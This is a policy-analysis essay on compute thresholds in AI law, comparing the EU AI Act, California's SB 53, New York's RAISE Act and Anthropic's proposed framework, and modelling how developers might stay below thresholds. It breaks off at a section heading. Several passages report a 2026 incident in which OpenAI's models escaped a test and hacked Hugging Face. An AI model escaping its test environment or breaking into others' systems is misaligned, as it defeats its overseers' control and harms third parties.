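The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, for companies of any size. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Act then classifies it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and users, so the threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has the burden of proof.

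The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is separate from the much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, that Commission guidelines use to indicate which models count as general-purpose. Separate provisions cover firms that modify another developer's model. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, according to Rijo.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers of these models with annual gross revenue above $500 million.

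SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the same compute figure with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It would have fully covered a laboratory that spends $150 million on computing to train a model but has no revenue, whereas SB 53 gives that laboratory only the lighter duties.

New York made a similar change. Its RAISE Act initially included a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. This made the two states' laws more consistent, but it removed a protection against capable small models, since distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the compute. Illinois has since adopted California's definition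 in SB 315.

Congress has been considering its own version. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, added a revenue threshold even to the basic category of "frontier developer", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In July, two of the draft's supporters, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill without that threshold. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and would give larger companies further duties.

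### The dispute over a 10^25 trigger

Anthropic's own proposal for federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, recommends covering developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

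On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill the next day in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post. On 30 November Sacks added that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed figure, and that large laboratories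 could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He had already accused Anthropic in August of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted strict rules to shut out competitors (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's framework addresses this objection with its second condition, which exempts most start-ups however much compute they use. The table applies the competing triggers to four hypothetical developers, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI. Each developer could try to rebut the EU presumption.

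| Developer | EU AI Act | California and New York | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue, $5 billion on research | Yes | Yes, strictest duties | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory without a product: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $600 million on research | Yes | Yes, lighter duties | No | No |
| Established software firm: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $800 million revenue, $200 million on research | Yes | No | Yes | No |
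| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million revenue, $60 million on research | Yes | No | No | No |

If the bill contains the same two conditions as the framework, Sacks's objection is wrong about the start-up but has some merit about the software firm. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at 2024 prices, which almost any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford. The compute condition would therefore exclude few such companies that wanted to train their own models, and more companies would meet the revenue condition as the AI market grows. If the bill has only the compute condition, it covers the start-up too, and the objection is much stronger.

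The charge of regulatory capture is harder to reconcile with the framework, because Anthropic would be subject to the duties itself while its smallest competitors would not. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 and cited the exemption for smaller companies as one of the law's merits. The charge still has some basis, since a mid-sized competitor could find the duties a heavier burden than Anthropic would.

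Safety advocates criticised the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on overriding state laws. These critics concentrated on the powers of auditors and the government, but the table also shows a gap in coverage. The laboratory without a product used ten times as much compute to train its model as the software firm did, yet only the software firm falls under Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act would impose at least the basic duties on the laboratory.

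Congress could meet Sacks's objection by raising the compute figure to 10^26, but duties attached to individual models would then miss capable models below that figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely that OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 10^26, although it matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding. Raising the revenue figure instead would spare the software firm and still cover the large laboratory, but it would not cover the laboratory without a product. Congress could cover that laboratory by applying the basic duties to every developer above 10^26, whatever its revenue.

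## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about which compute figure a law should use, but any figure works only if the models above it are generally more capable and more dangerous than those below. That relationship shifts over time, even if no developer tries to evade the rule. As training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute, including models that fall below a fixed threshold. Compute also gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, so the same threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the most advanced ones.

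### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, for example by improving a model's design or choosing better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the results of many tests on one scale, which let them compare models from different years. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

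C(t) = C(0) × 6^(−t).

If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If a legislature set its threshold at 10^26 because a dangerous ability first appears there, a developer could produce the same ability 15 months later with a tenth of the compute and owe no duties under the law.

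The tenfold drop takes 25 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and 12 months if it falls tenfold a year. The sixfold figure is an average across many tests, so the compute needed for a particular skill, such as planning the production of a virus, could fall faster or more slowly.

A drafter also cannot extend the formula indefinitely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the first tenfold drop, but it is a poor way to predict whether a university laboratory will soon match today's best models.

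### Reinforcement learning

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of post-training. California's law counts this compute, but it gives each operation the same weight as one used for pre-training, even though an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability.

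Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same amount on further pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates what the training alone achieved.

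In a second case, the score of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

With that ratio, a compute threshold can cover the wrong model. Suppose one developer pre-trains a model with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and does no further training. Another uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and a fifth of that amount for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the first model, though the second is probably much better at reasoning.

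Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that begins at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about seven months. Growth that fast cannot last, because developers soon have to buy more chips to sustain it, but it can change how compute relates to capability faster than a legislature can amend a law.

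Capabilities did start to improve faster at about this time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

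### Compute spent outside the model's own training

Some compute contributes to a model's abilities without being part of its own training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This takes compute to train the student, train the teacher, and generate examples with the teacher. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the first, even though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's measured ability with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta later used distillation for the small and medium versions of Llama 4.

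A legislature could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but the total would then overstate what some students can do. If a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, every student would exceed a threshold of 10^26, including one small enough to run on a phone and barely able to answer questions. A developer that trains a student on another company's model may also not know the teacher's compute. Testing the student directly would be more informative than adding up the compute of its predecessors.

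Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates, raises a similar problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an unusually high share. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and a quarter as much for synthetic data has used about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer exceeds a threshold of 10^26 if the law counts synthetic data, as the EU's does, but not if the law leaves it out, as President Biden's executive order did.

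Even a law that counts the compute used to make synthetic data leaves borderline cases. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and improve human-written text. In reinforcement learning, they often train a separate "reward model" to judge the main model's attempts, and Epoch AI finds that existing counting rules leave out the compute this takes. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a general-purpose checker for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

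Developers adopted all these methods because they work well. A firm could also use uncounted compute to stay under a threshold, but the count would be misleading even if no firm did this.

### More computation when people use the model

A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. Users can let it reason for longer, run it many times or connect it to other software. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5 per cent of attempts, and a program can check each answer. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

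1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or 50. Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training compute. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which makes a Claude model much more useful for writing software by giving it access to other programs and data. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without.

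No rule for counting training compute can account for how users will run the model, because the developer finishes counting before users decide. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do has to test it with good tools and plenty of compute, since a determined attacker would use both.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Until December 2026, public debate relied mostly on outsiders' estimates of how much compute leading models used. Then Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also charts how well successive Anthropic models predict text. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum, reports a clarification that the compute figures include reinforcement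 learning. If so, a law with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would leave out these models even if it counted post-training in full.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss quite capable models, and that regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and now recommends 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

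The disclosure weakens but doesn't refute Sacks's claim, made four days earlier, that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, because "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26.

That possibility matters under California law. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", but many of the duties, including publishing a report before releasing a model, apply only to models above that threshold. Most of a frontier developer's products can therefore be exempt from those duties. This is an argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating the developer as a company.

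McCandlish also pointed to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports a less specific explanation from the state, which found that the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold".

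That phrase could refer to the severity of the incident instead of the compute behind the model. SB 53 requires developers to report only certain incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify, however large the model was. Covering harmless break-ins would require a wider definition of an incident, while covering smaller models would require a compute threshold below 10^26. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

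### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning examined the opposite error in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold. As an invented example, if developers use 10^28 FLOP in a year and a fifth of it trains models that average 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, they produce 50 such models. The number of models grows as total training compute grows.

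Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 per cent ranges). They also expected each year to add more models than the last.

Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025. To match the forecast, that total would have to grow by about 38 per cent a year to reach 103 by the end of 2028, or by about 89 per cent a year to reach 306. At those rates, there would be roughly 54 to 86 models in December 2026. A count for this month would still be uncertain, because many developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its figures.

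The projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 come from Epoch AI's separate forecast for the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also gives a slow scenario, with about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and a fast scenario, with about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. The scenarios differ mainly in how much developers invest and how many compete near the top. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the number at the start of 2027 may be lower than the central forecast, since one leading developer has produced fewer models of that size than outsiders assumed.

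The total also depends on how a law defines a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them as two. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. As a threshold falls further behind the most advanced models, a forecast limited to notable models misses more of the developers who will have to comply.

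Covering hundreds of models is mostly wasted effort if the rule is meant to monitor the most advanced ones, but it may not be if the rule is meant to prevent a specific danger. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 today. It would be ordinary by 2028 standards, but it could help someone make a weapon just as well as today's model could.

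The two purposes also require a threshold to move in opposite directions. In its central forecast, Epoch AI assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. Both thresholds in the table start at 10^26 FLOP.

| Years from now | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs | Threshold that keeps covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
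| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Some of the disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic follows from this. Sacks wants the law to apply only to true frontier companies, which favours raising the threshold over time, while McCandlish's concern about capable models that the law doesn't cover favours lowering it. A legislature that has not chosen between these purposes cannot tell whether to raise or lower its threshold.

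### Hooker's critique and the case for updating

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known case against this kind of rule. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that thresholds in their current form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

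Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often outperform older, larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from the previous year. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the difference in parameters makes it seem, because Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion. The formula for training compute gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 therefore used almost a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. That is still a large efficiency gain for less than a year.

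Hooker's point about risk is harder to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they have the same training compute, but one may be much easier to misuse. Neither training compute nor a test of the underlying model's abilities can measure that difference.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these facts but argue that a threshold only has to select models for closer inspection, so it can be wrong about individual models if it is right on average. They add that legislators can update it. Epoch AI takes a similar position, partly because it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models with the largest compute budgets.

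A threshold that is right on average can still fail if its errors fall on the models that matter most. The most efficient developers are the most likely to build a very capable model below the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that they can include a market leader. In the earlier example of a first filter, a threshold selected 50 of 1,000 models for testing and caught 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. Suppose that, a year later, ten more models are dangerous and eight of them are below the threshold. The filter now catches 20 of 30. The legislature could lower the threshold to select 200 models. Testing them at $1 million each would cost $200 million, which is four times the original cost but much less than the cost of testing every model.

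Updating the threshold therefore works only if it happens often. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a legislature that reviews its threshold every year could set it at 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and still cover that capability until the next review. A legislature that expects to wait three years would need a threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would immediately cover a great many harmless models. The EU has an advantage because the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

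Leading developers are also considering a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set limits for themselves based partly on *pre-training loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit based on loss would capture some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. However, Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can differ in capability as much as GPT-4o and o1 did, so a regulator that used loss would still have to test the finished models.

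## When a threshold makes evasion worthwhile

Compute thresholds grow less accurate as training methods improve, even if no developer considers the law when planning a model. But developers know where the threshold is, and staying just below it can be profitable because the duties all begin at that point. They also know more about their models than the regulator does and can redesign them faster than a legislature can rewrite the rule.

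### How the incentive arises

A company with $600 million in revenue whose largest model used exactly 10^26 operations has no duties under California's SB 53. With 1 per cent more operations, the model would be almost the same, but the company would have to publish a safety framework and meet all the other duties of a large frontier developer. Income tax usually avoids such jumps by applying a higher rate only to the income above each threshold. A law with graduated duties would avoid them in a similar way.

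The regulator's lack of information makes this harder to correct. Guha and colleagues cite a 1993 book by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, whose model of regulation the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. A government pays a firm to produce something and observes only the final cost:

final cost = cost without any effort − savings from the manager's effort.

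One firm might produce the good for $80 million without trying to cut costs. Another might start at $100 million and work hard to save $20 million. Both report costs of $80 million, so the government cannot tell which firm is naturally efficient and which made an effort.

An AI regulator has the same difficulty when a developer reports using 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer may never have wanted a larger model, or it may have planned one above the threshold and made up the difference with methods the law does not count. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify what they say. Verification can expose a false statement, but it will not show whether a company decided against training a larger model.

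Laffont and Tirole proposed letting the firm choose from a set of contracts, so that its choice makes up for some of what the regulator doesn't know, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains. A threshold is a crude version of such a set, with two options, a smaller training run without duties or a larger one with them. A developer that picks the smaller run shows only that the duties would have cost it more than the extra compute was worth, not how dangerous the model is.

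Developers gain a further advantage when they can change their products quickly. Guha and colleagues observe that regulated firms often look for other ways to design or market a product. They quote a 2013 article on drug law in which Lykken warned that a system is vulnerable when the level of regulation depends on how firms characterise their products and those firms can innovate rapidly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that letting a regulator update the trigger may not solve the problem, because choosing a new one is also difficult.

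If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer planning a training run of 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP could get the same performance from 10^26 FLOP after about three weeks of average progress. A developer planning a run of 1.41 × 10^26 FLOP would have to wait about ten weeks. Progress is uneven, so developers couldn't count on those dates, but few legislatures could amend a statute in ten weeks.

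### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Guha and colleagues apply it to benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. If a high score would require a developer to register, the developer could subtly modify its model to fail the test while keeping the underlying ability.

Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits on pre-training loss that laboratories would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. These limits have the same weakness. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. One is that a developer can change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.

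Loss also doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop a less capable model before a more capable one. Such a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it scored 137 on a combined index of capability and o3 scored 149.

The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that laboratories could also use the delay to find better training methods. A rule based on a badly chosen measure can therefore leave the public with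 a riskier product than no rule at all.

Training compute is harder to manipulate than loss or a test score. Heim and Koessler point out that cutting compute usually makes a model less capable, whereas a developer could lower a benchmark score without giving up much. How badly Goodhart's law affects a threshold depends on how much a developer gives up by staying below it.

### A worked example

The following model uses invented figures to show when a developer would cut a training run to avoid a rule. The developer has enough chips for a run of C FLOP, which it values at

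value = $400 million × log10(C ÷ 10^24).

Each tenfold increase in compute is therefore worth another $400 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth $800 million. Any model above 10^26 also brings compliance costs of K million dollars. If the developer cuts its run to 10^26, it avoids those costs but loses $400 million × log10(C ÷ 10^26). It comes out ahead when

C < 10^26 × 10^(K ÷ 400).

Suppose K is 20. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would lose $16.6 million by shrinking it to stay under the threshold and save $20 million in compliance costs, so it shrinks the run. A developer planning 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would lose $45.6 million by doing the same, so it trains the model as planned and complies. The two choices are equally good at 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

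Now let the developer recover a share s of the lost value through methods the law does not count. The condition becomes

C < 10^26 × 10^(K ÷ (400 × (1 − s))).

The last column of the table assumes that developers plan 30 runs between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Compliance cost (K) | Share of lost value recovered (s) | Largest planned run that a developer would cut | Expected number of runs cut, out of 30 |
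|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | 1.12 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| $20 million | Half | 1.26 × 10^26 | 3 |
| $60 million | None | 1.41 × 10^26 | 4.5 |
| $60 million | Half | 2.00 × 10^26 | 9 |
| $20 million | Nine-tenths | 3.16 × 10^26 | 15 |

Developers would shrink a wider range of planned runs to avoid the rule if its duties cost more or if they had better substitutes for compute. A drafter who triples the cost of compliance without closing any loopholes also triples the number of runs that escape the rule. With good enough substitutes, half the models a duty was meant to cover can escape it, even if compliance is cheap. The rule doesn't affect the size of much larger runs. A developer planning 10^27 FLOP would have to give up $400 million to save $20 million, or $200 million if it could recover half the lost value.

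How much value a developer can recover depends partly on how the law counts compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that already has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer instead fine-tunes the old model on general data, again using less compute than the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, for example, it might add 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that used 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but neither stage exceeds the threshold on its own.

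California's law closes this loophole by counting later fine-tuning toward the total. In the example, this reduces s for that method to zero. Distillation would still work where the law leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

### Telling deterrence from evasion

A developer that cuts a training run to stay below a threshold hasn't necessarily evaded the rule, because it may have given up the activity that worried the legislature. Guha and colleagues raise this issue about Nvidia, which designed slower chips to stay within American export controls. They say regulators will have to determine whether such behaviour fulfils a rule's goals or undermines them. A firm near a threshold has five main ways to respond.

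| Response | Example | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk reduction | A developer removes the most dangerous biology papers from its training data and trains a smaller model | Falls |
| Redesign | It cuts the run and recovers the lost ability with uncounted methods | Stays about the same, or rises if those methods are less safe |
| Relabelling | An employer adds a nominal human reviewer to a hiring program and says the program is no longer an AI system | Stays about the same |
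| Relocation | A developer offers the model only in countries without the rule | Moves to other people, and may return |
| Concealment | It reports 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP after using 1.1 × 10^26 | Stays the same, and the regulator doesn't know about it |

The reviewer in the relabelling example is based on work by Yew and colleagues, who think firms could use such "human veneers" to argue that their software falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. A reviewer with enough time and authority to overrule the program might protect applicants. But people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so a nominal reviewer may change little except the product's legal category.

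To separate deterrence from evasion, a regulator can compare the firm's actual product with the one it would have released without the rule, and with a version that fully complied:

share of intended benefit = (risk without the rule − actual risk) ÷ (risk without the rule − risk with full compliance).

Suppose a model would have caused 100 units of expected harm without the rule and 60 with full compliance, a reduction of 40. If the developer drops a dangerous feature and the harm falls to 60 or less, the share of that reduction achieved is at least 1, and the rule has worked even though the developer owes no duties. If the developer drops the feature but recovers all the lost ability by other means, the harm stays at 100 and the share is zero, which is evasion. If it switches to a riskier training method and the harm rises to 110, the share is −0.25.

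A developer that cuts its run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP and does nothing else falls between these cases. Its model is slightly weaker, so the expected harm might fall to 97. The share is then only 0.075, because the public loses the testing and safeguards that would have produced most of the benefit. An evaluator who checked only whether the risk fell would count this as a success.

The regulator cannot observe the model a developer would have released without the rule, but it can look for indirect evidence. Internal plans may show that the developer shortened a training run after the law passed. Tests may show that the finished model performs dangerous tasks as well as models above the threshold. If the developer also advertises the smaller model as a full replacement for a larger one, it will struggle to argue that it gave up much capability.

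### How strong the incentive is in practice

The worked example suggests that leading developers gain too much from scale to limit their largest training runs. But they release many models, and most of Anthropic's in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold may be close to the planned size of important products even at a leading company. Those models are not evidence of evasion, since Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold that could cover many of them.

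The duties in current laws are also fairly light. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. If K were $0.5 million in the worked example, a developer would cut back only plans that exceeded the threshold by no more than 0.3 per cent. Yew and colleagues also cite an estimate that the Act could add up to 17 per cent to development costs. For a training run costing $70 million, that is about $12 million, enough to make a developer cut back plans up to about 7 per cent above the threshold.

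K can be much higher than the cost of the paperwork. If a duty delays a product that earns $10 million a week by two weeks, the developer loses $20 million in sales. *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* (The Information, September 2026) reported on a heavier duty proposed in Massachusetts, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. If each evaluation cost $5 million and the duty depended on a compute threshold, six evaluations over two years would add $30 million to K. That alone would make it worthwhile to cut plans of up to 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP to stay below the threshold.

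Light duties reduce evasion but may also protect the public less. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Pho reported that California state senator Scott Wiener criticized the governor for vetoing a broader bill and signing a narrower one that did not cover the hack. Firms have little reason to evade a rule that requires almost nothing of them, so a low rate of evasion doesn't show that a law is well designed.

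Some firms may want regulators to cover them. A customer may trust a supplier that meets legal safety standards, and a large company may welcome a rule that costs its smaller competitors more, which is part of Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) give another reason in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Well-placed standards for both can benefit both, because each can rely on the other to invest in safety. But weak standards for the specialist alone can make the product less safe.

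In the worked example, any benefit from being regulated reduces K. If legal status is worth $15 million to a developer and compliance costs $20 million, the net cost is $5 million, and the developer cuts only plans below 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. If the status is worth more than compliance costs, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to cross it. The benefit probably matters most to companies that sell to governments and large businesses, and less to a developer that gives its model away.

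These objections mean that fewer firms will respond to a threshold. *can we rely on law*, a post on the LessWrong forum, draws the opposite conclusion, that firms can always game rules set in advance, but the objections don't support it. Even if every rule can be evaded, a drafter can still prefer a rule that 5 per cent of its targets evade to one that half of them evade.

The worked example leaves out several things a drafter would need to estimate. It treats unused chips as worthless, but at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a developer saves about $7 million for every 10^25 FLOP it doesn't use. Counting that saving would raise the limit for a $20 million duty from 1.12 × 10^26 to about 1.23 × 10^26. Developers also cannot predict exactly how much post-training they will need, so a cautious one may aim well below the threshold. Concealment would require a separate calculation based on fines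 and the chance of detection.

The cost of compliance also depends on a company's other models and markets. Suppose crossing the threshold for the first time brings $50 million in company-wide costs, plus $5 million for each model. The company would cut its first large run to stay below 10^26 FLOP if it had planned to use less than 1.37 × 10^26, but it would cut later runs only if it had planned to use less than 1.03 × 10^26. A developer that sells in Europe has less to gain from staying below 10^26, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 and the European duties would still apply.

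## What firms have done when faced with thresholds

Nvidia's response to American export controls is the clearest documented case of a company redesigning an AI product around a threshold, and Guha and colleagues also use it as an example. These controls cover chips, not models. Chip makers publish their products' specifications, so outsiders can see how close each chip is to the limit. They can rarely do the same for a model's training compute.

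### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's slower chips

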